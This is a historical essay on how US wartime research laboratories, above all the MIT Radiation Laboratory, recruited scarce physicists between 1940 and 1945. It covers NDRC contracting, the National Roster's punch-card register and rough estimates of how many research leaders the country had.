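# How American Wartime Laboratories Competed for Physicists, 1940–1945

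## American physics and war research in 1940

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States ran several large weapons research programs at the same time, and all of them needed physicists. The programs covered the atomic bomb; radar, which finds ships and aircraft by timing radio echoes; countermeasures to jam enemy radar; the proximity fuze, a tiny radio set that explodes a shell near its target; rockets; and the detection of submarines by underwater sound. Universities ran the main laboratories with government money. Each laboratory hired its own staff, so they competed for the same people, and some physicists worked on two or three of these programs before the war ended.

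War research rarely lacked money, but experienced physicists were much harder to find at short notice. In *Scientists Against Time* (1946), the official history of the agency that paid for most of this work, James Phinney Baxter wrote that manpower set the limit in the long run. When Congress was late with its appropriations in July 1941, the trustees of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to underwrite half a million dollars of salaries at the radar laboratory on their campus, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. agreed to underwrite another half million. Congress provided the funds soon afterwards.

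### Where the physicists worked

American physicists numbered only a few thousand, though the profession had grown quickly. Between 1925 and 1932 the General Education Board, a Rockefeller-supported foundation, gave $19 million to develop science departments at leading universities (Physics Today, 1970). Rockefeller money also paid for the National Research Fellowships, which from 1919 let outstanding new PhDs continue their research at a university.

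As a result, much of the country's nuclear research was in universities. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Academy in World War II* lists the groups whose findings on uranium fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) had suggested by March 1940 that an explosive might be possible. Four were at universities: Columbia, Virginia, Minnesota and Wisconsin. One was at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research foundation, and one was at the Naval Research Laboratory.

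Government laboratories attracted few outstanding scientists in peacetime. Baxter blamed lower pay and less freedom than scientists had in industry or at a university, and added that routine testing threatened to overwhelm these laboratories as soon as a war began. Industry had strong research staffs in electronics at companies such as Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse. But those companies were about to receive enormous weapons orders, so in the summer of 1940 the organizers of war research decided to recruit sparingly from industry at first and to draw mainly on the universities.

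Radar has nothing to do with the atomic nucleus, but radar work drew on nuclear physicists because the two fields used similar equipment. Ernest Lawrence developed the cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at Berkeley. It uses a magnet to hold charged particles on a circular path and a voltage to push them forward every half turn. The voltage has to reverse in step with the particles, millions of times a second, and producing it is radio engineering. Berkeley Lab's *The Headmaster and His School* describes how two of Lawrence's students, one of whom had come from General Electric's research laboratory, built a high-power radio-frequency oscillator in the early 1930s. A radar transmitter also needs high radio power, in bursts of a microsecond or two, and its receiver has to pick out a very faint echo. Physicists who had spent years counting nuclear particles were used to amplifying faint, short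 electrical pulses.

Some of them had first experimented with radio. Lawrence and Merle Tuve, boyhood friends, built an early short-wave transmitting station together. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Lawrence (2024), Tuve and Gregory Breit were later the first to bounce short-wave radio pulses off the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper layer of the atmosphere, and their technique led directly to radar. By the early 1930s Lawrence and Tuve each led a team of nuclear physicists.

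The people best prepared to measure the properties of uranium were also among the best prepared to build radar sets. Edwin McMillan's wartime career shows how many projects could use the same skills. Weiner's 1972 interview *Edwin McMillan* follows him from cyclotrons at Berkeley to war work at MIT, underwater sound at San Diego, and finally the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Each move took an experienced physicist away from one project to staff another.

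### Contracts, and who did the hiring

The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which paid for this work, began with Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who had been vice-president of MIT and became president of the Carnegie Institution in 1939. He also chaired the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a federal body that ran its own flight research laboratories and placed some contracts with universities. Bush wanted a similar body for all other weapons. He proposed it to President Roosevelt on June 12, 1940, as German armies crossed France, and Roosevelt agreed. The NDRC formally came into existence on June 27.

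Its other civilian members were James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard; Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT; Frank Jewett, who headed both Bell Telephone Laboratories and the National Academy of Sciences; Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech); and the Commissioner of Patents. The Army and the Navy each sent one officer.

Jewett did not think his own Academy was the natural home for the work, although it already existed to give the government scientific advice. The Academy could answer questions from government departments but could not seek out military problems, and a Comptroller General's ruling required it to find working funds itself before it could administer research for anyone. The NDRC had money from the President and could start projects on its own initiative.

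An early draft of the law Bush had in mind would have let the NDRC build and operate laboratories. The drafters later dropped that power, and at its first meeting, on July 2, the committee decided to contract its research out. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, call this radical for its time, since the federal government then paid for very little research outside government except in agriculture. The decision also meant that physicists worked for a university or a company. In a federal laboratory system they would have been on the federal payroll, and a central office might have decided where they worked.

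A typical contract started in one of the NDRC's sections, small groups of scientists that each handled one kind of military problem. The section wrote a proposal with a plan of work, possible contractors, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on proposals at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision. A letter of intent then went to the contractor, which usually started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. The contractor promised to investigate a stated problem and report by a stated date, and chose its own methods. The government repaid the contractor's expenses and a share of its overhead. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, and both sides understood that good progress would bring an extension.

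To find contractors, Jewett wrote to 725 colleges and universities about their staff and facilities, and Conant followed up with fifty of the best equipped. The NDRC preferred institutions that could do a job with the fewest new people and the least new equipment. Bush and his colleagues hoped at first to leave scientists in their own laboratories, which suited most of the scientists and also the university presidents who wanted to keep their staffs together. The chemists were able to work this way for many months.

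Radar and rocket research had to be done in central laboratories from the start, because both needed airfields and large groups of people in one place, and rockets also needed firing ranges. A central laboratory could not find enough staff among its host university's faculty. By 1945 the staff of the MIT radar laboratory came from 69 academic institutions, and only one MIT professor sat on its steering committee. The countermeasures laboratory at Harvard had more people from California institutions than from Harvard. Each of those recruits had left a department, and often another war contract. To hire a physicist from a rival project, a laboratory generally needed a release, meaning the current employer's agreement to let him go.

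In June 1942 two Navy blimps collided off New Jersey during a test of underwater flares, killing five civilian scientists. Universities had paid the men, so the federal compensation law for government employees did not cover them (Kline and Dexter, *Secret Weapons, Forgotten Sacrifices*, 2016). Bush drafted a special bill for the families, which became law in March 1944 and declared four of the dead to have been civil employees.

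### What Bush, Conant and Groves controlled

On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) by executive order and made Bush its director. The new agency could take a weapon past research into development, and also covered military medicine. The NDRC became an advisory body within OSRD. Conant took over as NDRC chairman and served as Bush's deputy.

Bush could now reject an NDRC proposal or go ahead without one, and he and his executive secretary, Irvin Stewart, decided the form of every contract. Bush also had direct access to the President. Conant oversaw the NDRC's divisions, whose chiefs dealt with the laboratories from week to week. Together, Bush and Conant could start a laboratory, set the priority of its work, and support its requests to draft boards, but neither could order a physicist to leave Rochester for Cambridge. The contractors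 did most of the recruiting. OSRD itself employed only about 850 people full time at its peak, while the MIT radar laboratory alone grew to nearly 4,000.

The bomb project began inside this system but later left it. Roosevelt appointed a small uranium committee in October 1939, and the NDRC absorbed it in June 1940. The committee spent modestly for more than a year, partly because the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. In October 1941 Bush put the case for a bomb to Roosevelt, who told him to proceed. On December 18, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, Conant announced an all-out effort to the uranium group, by then called Section S-1. Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes the meeting as enthusiastic and urgent.

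The Army joined the uranium project because the project needed factories. In June 1942 Bush made Conant chairman of a new S-1 Executive Committee in charge of OSRD's remaining uranium research. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, the Army took responsibility for engineering design, buying materials and choosing sites. It set up the Manhattan Engineer District for this work in August, and in September it put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had supervised the Pentagon's construction, in command of the project.

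The Army took over OSRD's research contracts after it took over the factories. The National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* dates the transfer of the contracts to March 31, 1943, while OSTI and Gross and Sampat put the end of OSRD's role at May 1. By then OSRD had written over 100 fission contracts worth $19 million, compared with $28 million spent on radar. The Army now paid for the work, but the contractors stayed in place under Groves, who had to deal with them as Bush had.

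Bush and Conant kept a say in the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush set up a Military Policy Committee to oversee it, with help from Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The committee's own report describes it as in general charge of making the bomb and planning its use. It lists as members Bush, with Conant as his alternate; Groves, who had executive charge; an admiral; and another general. Bush hoped the arrangement would bring scientists closer to the decisions, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In February 1943 Conant and Tolman also became Groves's official scientific advisers, having advised him informally since 1942.

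Conant chaired the committee responsible for radar, fuzes and rockets while advising the general who was staffing a bomb laboratory. Whenever the bomb project tried to recruit a radar physicist, Conant and Bush had obligations to both projects.

### The main laboratories

The radar laboratory at MIT and Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had almost the same name. According to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, the radar laboratory's founders chose "Radiation Laboratory" to suggest nuclear physics like Berkeley's and so hide their radar work. The Berkeley laboratory was much older. Lawrence acquired its first building, a disused engineering laboratory, in August 1931, according to Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science*. The dates below for the two laboratories that the bomb project created come from the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*.

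| Laboratory | Place | Director | Wartime task | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Radiation Laboratory | University of California, Berkeley | Ernest Lawrence | Separating uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, with magnets | August 1931 |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Lee DuBridge | Microwave radar | November 1940 |
| Metallurgical Laboratory | University of Chicago | Arthur Compton (project leader) | The nuclear reactor and plutonium production | January 1942 |
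| Radio Research Laboratory | Harvard University | Frederick Terman | Radar countermeasures | 1942 |
| Applied Physics Laboratory | Silver Spring, Maryland | Merle Tuve | Proximity fuze | 1942 |
| Los Alamos | New Mexico | Robert Oppenheimer | Bomb design | March 1943 (first staff arrive) |

Arthur Compton was the brother of MIT's president. Besides these six, Caltech ran the main rocket program, and Columbia, Harvard and the University of California had large underwater sound laboratories.

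### Why the supply could not grow in time

On December 14, 1940, Frank Whitmore, a chemist and dean at Pennsylvania State College, wrote to Bush about the coming shortage of scientists. Most people in rearmament were worried about a bottleneck in machine tools, the machines that cut metal parts for other machines. Whitmore told Bush that a couple of years could bring great progress with machine tools, but that training a scientist could hardly take much less than ten.

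Training a physicist to lead a research group took about ten years: four of college, three or four for a doctorate and a few more of research experience. A student who entered college in the fall of 1940 would have been ready around 1950.

Students already partway through their training could arrive sooner, but there were few of them. American universities produced about 150 new physics PhDs a year just before the war, according to the optics society Optica, and the number fell steeply once the war began. Five years at the prewar rate would have added about 750 people, most of them beginners. OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in its first budget year to $142.5 million in its third. The need for physicists clearly grew much faster than 150 new PhDs a year could meet, though it did not grow twenty-three-fold, because the money also paid for chemistry, medicine and a great deal of hardware.

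Whitmore's argument holds better for some jobs than for others. Microwave radar was so new that hardly any older engineers knew it, and bright recent graduates learned it quickly. By Baxter's figures, almost a third of the staff-rated employees at the MIT Radiation Laboratory in March 1944 were under twenty-six. A laboratory could train such people on the job in months if it had experienced physicists to set the problems and run the groups, but nobody could train more experienced physicists in time.

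Stewart calculated that by October 1941, two months before Pearl Harbor, government contracts had involved 78 percent of the top physicists and 52 percent of the top chemists listed in the directory *American Men of Science*. He was counting his own agency's successes, and "involved" may cover anything from a full-time post to occasional advice. Even so, the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Harvard countermeasures laboratory and Los Alamos all opened after that date, and they had to look for many of their senior people in laboratories already doing war work.

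## Counting the physicists: the National Roster and the estimates for 1940

In the summer of 1940 nobody had a reliable count of American physicists. Scientific societies listed their members and universities listed their staffs, but the federal government had no central record of people's skills. Two efforts to fill the gap began within days of each other. On June 28, the day after the NDRC was created, government officials met representatives of the scientific societies and began organizing the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, a register of Americans with scientific or professional training. Baxter writes that Jewett and Conant also started their survey of the leading universities within the NDRC's first week.

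### How the Roster worked

The National Resources Planning Board, a federal agency, planned the Roster and ran it jointly with the Civil Service Commission, which recruited federal employees. Leonard Carmichael, a psychologist and the president of Tufts College, directed it until late 1944. In a letter of January 16, 1941, which the auction house Swann Galleries later offered for sale, President Roosevelt thanked Carmichael for sending him the questionnaire and said he was glad to hear that the "punch-card index" was working out well. In 1942 Roosevelt moved the Roster to the War Manpower Commission, the new agency in charge of civilian labor. The Roster later administered the reserved list of research workers there.

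Carmichael (1941) explained the Roster's method in *O cadastro americano do pessoal científico e especializado*, the Portuguese translation of an article he wrote for American personnel officials. The Roster was an idea in August 1940, and by December it was ready to serve defense agencies. Before his staff could write a questionnaire, they had to divide every science into its specialties, and they were astonished to find that nobody had done so before. They divided chemistry alone into 191 kinds of work.

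The staff took names and addresses first from the membership lists of professional societies. They started with the fields that government agencies needed most, and when two fields were equally important, they chose the one with poorer records. Society lists supplied the names of about 60,000 engineers. The lists were far from complete in chemistry. The American Chemical Society had 25,000 members, but the Roster found more than 40,000 other chemists who belonged to no society.

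Each person received at least two forms. A general questionnaire asked about age, citizenship, education, jobs and military status. Experts wrote technical questionnaires for about fifty fields. Each listed the field's specialties, and the recipient marked those in which he considered himself most competent. The forms also asked about scientific hobbies, because a biologist who designed radio circuits in his spare time might be more useful to the government as a communications engineer.

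When the forms came back to Washington, clerks used code manuals to turn the answers into numbers, which they punched into cards. Each person needed five 80-column cards. A three-digit code, for example, stood for a foreign region that the person knew well. Carmichael wrote that with these codes the staff could, within minutes, pick out the scientists in any field who had close experience of Libya or French Indochina.

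Carmichael explained how a request worked with an invented example, in which a defense agency wants a radio physicist who specializes in ultra-short waves and electronics. He must have adequate German and Spanish, know French research methods, hold a commission in the Army reserve, fall within a certain age group and live in a certain part of the country. The staff would look up the code for each requirement and run the cards through sorting machines. Sorting machines of the period read one column at a time and sorted the cards by the position of the hole, so each pass removed the people who failed one requirement. The Roster modeled its selection system on a file of federal employees that the Civil Service Commission had just built. For that file, an examiner read the full questionnaires of everyone the machines had selected and sent the suitable names to the hiring agency.

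The agency then had a list of names and qualifications. It still had to persuade the physicist to come and obtain his release.

A mark on a questionnaire showed that a physicist worked on short waves, but not how well. Carmichael knew this, and the Roster appointed an advisory committee of prominent scientists in each field it covered. The members served without pay and judged candidates for highly specialized jobs.

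Carmichael also hoped the Roster would reduce the damage that recruiting did to existing work. It could help a defense agency find someone with equivalent training, whom the agency would otherwise never have heard of, when it might have broken up a research group, a university department or a company's staff. This was the Roster's main potential benefit to laboratories competing for the same people, and it depended on such equivalents existing.

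By April 1941 the Roster had contacted about 200,000 people. Physicists had returned 92 percent of their questionnaires, and 24,000 members of the American Chemical Society had filled in theirs. According to Baxter, the Roster eventually registered 690,000 men and women at a cost of $1.5 million, or a little over two dollars each. About one in a hundred of them was a physicist.

### What the figure of 6,800 counted

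In its 1941 *Statistical Survey of the Learned World*, the Roster estimated that the country had 6,800 physicists, compared with 60,000 chemists and 57,800 electrical engineers. Its other estimates included 5,500 mathematicians, 3,400 chemical engineers, 3,400 psychologists and 2,570 radio engineers.

Baxter objected that these figures rested on each person's own estimate of his abilities and included thousands of people with no qualifications for research. The objection is fair, but it is little help in judging the figure for physics, because the seven fields total about 139,000 people and most of Baxter's "thousands" could have been chemists and electrical engineers.

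Weiner's *Physics in the Great Depression* gives a better figure for physics, an estimated 4,600 physicists working in the United States in the spring of 1941, about half of them with doctorates. The estimate comes from an April 1942 report by the American Institute of Physics, the federation of the physics societies.

That is 2,200 fewer than the Roster's total. The two counts probably differ because they were based on different questions. A high school teacher, factory manager or retiree with a physics degree could reasonably tick the boxes on a physics questionnaire, and so could an engineer who knew some optics.

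The Institute ran into the same difficulty when it built its own register of physicists in the 1950s. White describes the process in *American Physicists in the current quarter century*, a 1956 review of the profession's growth. The staff received nearly 15,000 completed questionnaires from people known to be physicists or deeply interested in physics, and judged that slightly more than 13,000 of these people were physicists. They then removed about 1,350 students and retired people and about 1,900 whose main specialty was something else, which left 10,000 professional physicists. That is about two-thirds of the people who returned a form, roughly the same share as 4,600 out of 6,800. The match may be partly luck, because the two mailings went to differently chosen groups, but it suggests that normally about a third of the people who answer a physics questionnaire are not working as physicists.

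White also warned that no accurate total was possible, because physicists did not agree on who counted as a physicist. He estimated that roughly 20,000 people in the mid-1950s met a looser standard, having the education and experience for serious work in physics. This was twice the number on the register.

Society membership is a poor substitute for a count of physicists. The American Physical Society, founded in 1899, had only hundreds of members for its first two decades, grew modestly after the First World War, and grew rapidly after the Second. A physicist could belong to several societies or to none, so adding up the lists would count some people more than once and miss others. White noted that society members tended to be older than physicists outside the societies, so a laboratory that recruited from a membership list would have missed many of the younger people, who learned microwave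 radar fastest.

Doctorates are easier to count because universities award them on a known date. Weiner gives more than 1,400 physics doctorates for 1931 to 1940, double the number for the decade before. The average rose from about 70 a year in the 1920s to 140 a year in the 1930s, close to the rate of about 150 a year just before the war. About 2,100 people earned physics doctorates over the two decades.

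This total fits the Institute's estimate, since half of 4,600 is 2,300, but the two figures don't cover exactly the same people. The total leaves out about 100 talented physicists who had come from Europe to escape the Nazis, as well as some older physicists who had taken their degrees before 1921. It also includes some of the 2,100 who had died or left the field. The Depression hit new PhDs hardest, especially from the fall of 1933. Many lived on one small fellowship after another, and some gave up physics.

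Recruiters in 1940 could not easily get even these doctorate figures. White calls M. H. Trytten's work, published in January 1945, a pioneer study of how many physics PhDs the country produced. Reliable figures for bachelor's and master's degrees in physics began only in 1946.

### From 6,800 names to several hundred research leaders

A laboratory director in 1940 mainly wanted to know how many physicists could lead a research group. Nobody counted them, but one can roughly estimate their number by starting with everyone who called himself a physicist and subtracting one category at a time.

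| Group | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who called themselves physicists | The Roster's 6,800, or more if those who did not return the form were physicists too | 6,800–7,400 |
| Physicists at work | The Institute's 4,600, with an error of about 10 percent either way | 4,100–5,100 |
| Physicists with doctorates | About half of those at work, checked against the number of degrees awarded since 1921 | 2,100–2,400 |
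| Those with several years of research since the doctorate | Leave out the most recent three to five years of graduates, at 150 a year | 1,350–1,950 |
| Those able to lead a research group | Between a quarter and a half of the experienced people | 350–1,000 |

The figures come from 1941, but a single year's graduates would change them by much less than the uncertainty in the assumptions.

The requirement of three to five years of experience follows from the roughly ten years it took to train a research leader. The rule is too strict in some cases, because a gifted physicist could run a group two years after his doctorate, and some industrial physicists led research without a doctorate.

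The share of experienced physicists who could lead research is the weakest part of the calculation, because it is a judgment not based on a survey. Many people with doctorates taught at colleges where they had little time or equipment for research. According to White's figures, 47 percent of physicists worked mainly in research and development in 1951, and 37 percent mainly taught. The research share was probably lower in 1940, before the war and the government contracts that followed it enlarged research. But physicists with doctorates presumably did more research than those without, which would raise the share for this group. About a third seems a reasonable middle value, which gives between 450 and 650 people.

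By Baxter's figures, the MIT Radiation Laboratory had 925 men with staff ratings in March 1944. Many were engineers or recent graduates, and most did not need to be leaders. But if one in ten had to be an experienced research leader, that laboratory alone would have needed more than ninety, or between 9 and 26 percent of all the leaders in the estimate. The other weapons programs and the companies that were to manufacture the equipment also needed leaders.

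Engineers and mathematicians could make up for some of the shortage of physicists. By the Roster's count, the country had more than eight electrical engineers for every physicist. Engineers were most useful on projects that could build on established practice, but there was very little established practice in microwave radar in 1940.

### Whom the Roster could find

According to Baxter, the Roster was invaluable for finding out which American scientists spoke Italian, but recruiters used it more to find the rank and file than to obtain key men. The people who hired physicists and chemists for OSRD and its contractors already knew the outstanding men in each field, and those men told them about promising younger ones.

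Baxter shared the OSRD leaders' confidence in their own methods, but the small size of the profession supports him. With about 2,300 physics doctorates in the country and 150 new ones a year, the heads of a few dozen physics departments could between them have known almost every young physicist with a strong research record. They could also say who worked well with others or could build working equipment, which the punch cards did not record.

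The armed services had relied on this kind of personal knowledge before the war. The National Academy of Sciences quotes General Henry Arnold, the wartime head of the Army's air forces, as saying that he used to bring the Academy research problems that were too hard for his own staff. The Academy gathered scientists from all over the country to discuss each problem, then farmed out the work.

The Roster's advisory committees were supposed to add this kind of judgment to the punch cards. But a committee of the most eminent physicists available would have consisted largely of people a laboratory director could telephone himself. The Roster also came too late for the first round of hiring. The MIT Radiation Laboratory opened in November 1940, a month before Carmichael considered the Roster ready.

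A central file was more useful in a field larger than physics, such as chemistry, because no group of professors could know 60,000 chemists, most of whom belonged to no society. By April 1941 the Roster was searching every day for chemists who specialized in explosives, physicists trained in aerodynamics, and psychologists who knew Spanish and Portuguese. Each request combined a profession with an unusual specialty or skill, and a sorting machine is well suited to such searches.

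The Roster could also help find physicists whom university departments had lost track of. Weiner writes that in the middle and late 1930s, the search for work had taken many physicists into jobs they had not previously considered, such as prospecting with geophysical teams in the oil fields. A professor might have lost touch with a student who had gone to Texas in 1936, but the Roster had the student's address and specialties if he had filled in the questionnaire.

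Carmichael's hope that the Roster would spare existing research groups was realistic for junior staff, because a laboratory that needed someone to build amplifiers could take any of several hundred people. It was much less realistic for senior physicists. There were perhaps 600 research leaders across all branches of physics, and by October 1941 most of the leading physicists were already doing some government work, so a laboratory might find no one free even if the Roster listed them all correctly.

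### The university survey and the Office of Scientific Personnel

Jewett and Conant wrote to colleges and universities to ask about whole institutions. Because the contractors did most of the recruiting, the NDRC needed to know which departments were strong and did not need a list of every physicist in the country. Jewett and Conant could begin identifying the strong departments months before the Roster had any cards to sort.

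The two men were well placed to judge the replies. Jewett had earned a doctorate in physics at Chicago and taught at MIT before he joined the telephone industry. He had known Bush since 1917, when both worked on submarine detection for the Navy, and he later brought Bush into the engineering division of the National Research Council, the body through which the Academy organized committees and studies. Relying on such acquaintances helped the NDRC start quickly, but it also favored institutions that its members already knew. A physicist at a small college without a well-placed friend was easier to overlook, but could register with the Roster, which was open to anyone who could show scientific ability.

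In April 1941 Bush added a third source of help, the Office of Scientific Personnel. The National Research Council set it up to help recruit scientists, under a contract between the NDRC and the Academy. Henry Barton, the director of the American Institute of Physics, ran it first, followed by Joseph Morris in June 1941 and Homer Dodge in September 1942. Trytten took over in July 1944, a few months before his study of doctorates came out.

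One of the office's jobs was to evaluate the Roster's records, which made up for the weakness Baxter complained of. A physicist's questionnaire gave his own opinion of his abilities, and the office could compare that with the opinion of people who knew the field. The office's first director already ran the organization to which the physics societies belonged.

The NDRC paid for the office, which also worked for the Army, the Navy and other agencies. One of its first important assignments was for the Army's Signal Corps. Conant had visited England in March 1941 and seen that the British were short of people to operate their radar warning network. He suggested sending Americans with some knowledge of electronics to help run it. The United States would then have radar specialists with combat experience if it entered the war. Roosevelt approved, and the Signal Corps set up the Electronics Training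 Group.

The office's Radio Section recruited for the group. Baxter gives much of the credit to George Bailey, president of the American Radio Relay League, an association of radio amateurs. Between August and November 1941, 350 men went to England, and the total reached 2,000 by December 1943.

The Signal Corps needed many people with a common skill, and most of them did not have to be able to do original research. Lists and questionnaires were much better suited to this task than to finding a few physicists who could design a new kind of radar set. The Signal Corps also became another employer competing for the same people. A young man who understood radio circuits could be useful at a radar laboratory in Massachusetts or a radar station in England, and in the fall of 1941 the NDRC was paying for the office that helped send him to England.

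## Radar takes the first physicists, 1940–1941

The MIT Radiation Laboratory began recruiting in October 1940, while Carmichael's staff were still preparing the National Roster. Its organizers wanted physicists for microwave radar, which uses wavelengths of about ten centimeters or less. The Army and Navy already had radar, but their sets used much longer waves.

The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so shorter waves make a narrower beam. At ten centimeters, an antenna 75 centimeters wide, small enough for the nose of an aircraft, gives a beam about 8 degrees wide. At one and a half meters, the wavelength of the British airborne sets of 1940, the same antenna cannot form a beam at all. A narrow beam can separate two targets that are close together, and it picks up fewer confusing echoes from the ground.

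### The magnetron and the Microwave Committee

Karl Compton headed the NDRC's work on detection, and in the summer of 1940 he set up a section for microwaves, usually called the Microwave Committee. Its chairman was Alfred Loomis, a lawyer and investment banker who had retired from Wall Street to do physics in his own laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. Baxter lists five members from industry, one each from Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope. The others were Edward Bowles, an MIT electrical engineer who acted as secretary, and Ernest Lawrence, the only university physicist.

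Loomis already knew many physicists. Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist whom Lawrence soon recruited for radar, later wrote in the biography *Alfred Lee Loomis* that Loomis came to Berkeley in 1939 to help Lawrence raise money for a giant cyclotron, and sought out the younger staff to ask about their experiments. Loomis was also the anonymous friend of the American Physical Society who, during the Depression, paid publication charges for authors who could not afford them.

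The committee soon concluded that microwaves were the most promising direction for radar, but it had no transmitter powerful enough. The best American tube, the klystron, produced about one watt at ten centimeters. A small MIT group that spent the summer at Tuxedo Park could not make further progress without a stronger source.

John Randall and Harry Boot invented the cavity magnetron in February 1940 in Mark Oliphant's laboratory at the University of Birmingham. The device is a copper block with a ring of hollows cut into it. A magnet makes electrons circle past the hollows, where they set up powerful microwave oscillations. A British mission under Henry Tizard brought one to the United States that September, and it produced about 15 kilowatts when Bell Telephone Laboratories tested it.

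Britain had the magnetron but could not spare the people to develop all its possible uses because, as Alvarez explains, everyone with the right skills was already working on the immediate problems of the war. The mission therefore urged the Americans to specialize in microwaves and to set up a large central laboratory like those in Britain. It also advised them to hire nuclear physicists, who in Britain had adapted to the new technology faster than professional radio engineers.

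Nuclear physicists and radar designers used some similar equipment, but this was probably less important than the British advice seems to suggest. Lee DuBridge, who became the laboratory's director, had built a cyclotron, but he told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of Lee DuBridge*, that the microwave equipment at MIT was completely unfamiliar to him. He said it had little in common with a cyclotron's oscillators beyond the basic laws of electromagnetism. Nuclear physicists mainly brought practice in building apparatus that nobody had built before.

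### Choosing MIT and Lee DuBridge

Since the NDRC could not run a laboratory itself, it first considered paying the Carnegie Institution to run one in Washington, or taking space at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Baxter writes that the organizers decided it would be easier to assemble academic scientists at a university. MIT was near the sea, could use Boston's airport, and had nearly twenty staff members who had worked with microwaves.

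On October 18 the Microwave Committee voted unanimously to recommend MIT for the laboratory. Compton had reluctantly agreed the day before to take it. Because he was MIT's president, he stayed out of the formal decision. The NDRC approved the contract a week later, with initial funding of $455,000.

Lawrence did not want to direct the laboratory himself, and on October 15 he telephoned DuBridge at the University of Rochester. According to Wikipedia's *Lee A. DuBridge*, Lawrence called from Alfred Loomis's New York apartment and would say only that the matter was secret and very important. DuBridge took the train that evening and accepted the job the next day, before the laboratory had a contract.

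DuBridge, 39, was chairman of the Rochester physics department and dean of the faculty. According to Goodstein's *Interview with Lee A. DuBridge* (1982), he had taken up nuclear physics under the influence of Lawrence's work, and by the fall of 1938 Rochester had a working cyclotron. Lawrence could therefore judge him as a physicist and an organizer. Like other department heads, DuBridge had already written to Bush to offer his department's help, but he told Aaserud that he doubted the letter had anything to do with his appointment.

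### Recruiting through friends

Lawrence took charge of finding the staff. Alvarez writes that he traveled around the country recruiting his former students and their colleagues from cyclotron laboratories modeled on his own. Lawrence also gave up Alvarez, Edwin McMillan and Winfield Salisbury from his own staff. Loomis closed the Tuxedo Park laboratory in November so that its staff could also move to MIT.

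DuBridge began recruiting at once. He and Lawrence called on Louis Turner at Princeton, and DuBridge went to a seminar at Indiana University to sound out two senior men, Isidor Rabi of Columbia and Wheeler Loomis of Illinois (no relation to Alfred). In late October, about 600 physicists came to MIT for a conference on applied nuclear physics, which let the recruiters approach many people in a few days. On October 30, Alfred Loomis and Compton gave a lunch in Boston for about two dozen recruits, who signed secrecy agreements before they learned what the laboratory would do.

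Because of this secrecy, a professor had to decide whether to leave his department, in a country still at peace, for a project that nobody would describe to him. He was much more likely to agree if he knew and trusted the person who asked. DuBridge himself had boarded a train after one telephone call from Lawrence.

| Physicist | Came from | How he came to join |
|---|---|---|
| Lee DuBridge | Rochester | Lawrence telephoned him in October 1940 |
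| Kenneth Bainbridge | Harvard | Lawrence recruited him in the fall of 1940 |
| Luis Alvarez, Edwin McMillan, Winfield Salisbury | Berkeley | Lawrence sent them from his own laboratory in November 1940 |
| Isidor Rabi | Columbia | DuBridge sounded him out in October 1940 |
| Jerrold Zacharias, Norman Ramsey | Rabi's circle at Columbia | Rabi brought them with him |
| Ray Herb | Wisconsin | Lawrence recruited him early on |
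| Robert Bacher | Cornell | He visited around Christmas 1940 and decided to join |
| Wheeler Loomis | Illinois | DuBridge asked him to become associate director in early 1941 |

Many of these men then recruited others. DuBridge told Aaserud that he hired his good friends in physics, who called in their friends, who called in theirs. Gerald Tape, for example, was doing cyclotron research at Cornell and had not heard of radar. According to ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*, part of an online archive of engineering history, he knew at first only that Bacher had gone to a laboratory at MIT. Tape followed him there in February 1942.

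Frederick Terman, an engineer from Stanford, also recruited his friends when he organized the countermeasures group at MIT before it moved to Harvard, but they were mostly electrical engineers. DuBridge thought personal acquaintance explained why one laboratory hired mainly physicists and the other mainly engineers. The nature of the work cannot explain the difference, because both laboratories worked on microwave and radio equipment.

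Recruiting through friends was fast, and it brought in people whose abilities someone at the laboratory could vouch for. But when one senior man left a university, it could also lose several of his colleagues and students.

### Leave, pay and the work of Wheeler Loomis

Most of the early recruits could keep their university posts. DuBridge took leave from Rochester and moved his family to a Boston suburb. Leave made it easier to join, because the laboratory depended on a contract that the government might not renew, and a physicist on leave could expect to return to his department when the work ended.

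Universities also had a say in whether their physicists left. Soon after Ray Herb left Wisconsin for MIT, he asked his colleague Ragnar Rollefson to join him. Rollefson told Nebeker in *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson* that the university's president refused, saying MIT already had too many physicists. The United States had not yet entered the war, and the laboratory had to wait. Rollefson went to MIT later.

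Professors probably did not come to Cambridge for the money. The laboratory set the salaries of people on academic leave according to what their universities had paid them, while recruits from industry earned more. By 1942 the differences were so large that administrators feared for morale and began giving selective merit raises.

Wheeler Loomis oversaw personnel and administration from January 1941. He had run the physics department at Illinois since 1929, and *Francis Wheeler Loomis* (Seitz 1991) describes how he had assembled a distinguished young faculty there by 1939 despite the Depression. DuBridge had thus given the job of hiring to someone who had spent ten years picking out good young physicists and persuading them to move to a small town in the Midwest.

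One staff member joked that DuBridge said yes and Loomis said no. Seitz describes Loomis more kindly, crediting both men with paying close attention to the needs of people in every rank and tactfully resisting interference from Washington. That resistance helped keep staffing decisions in Cambridge.

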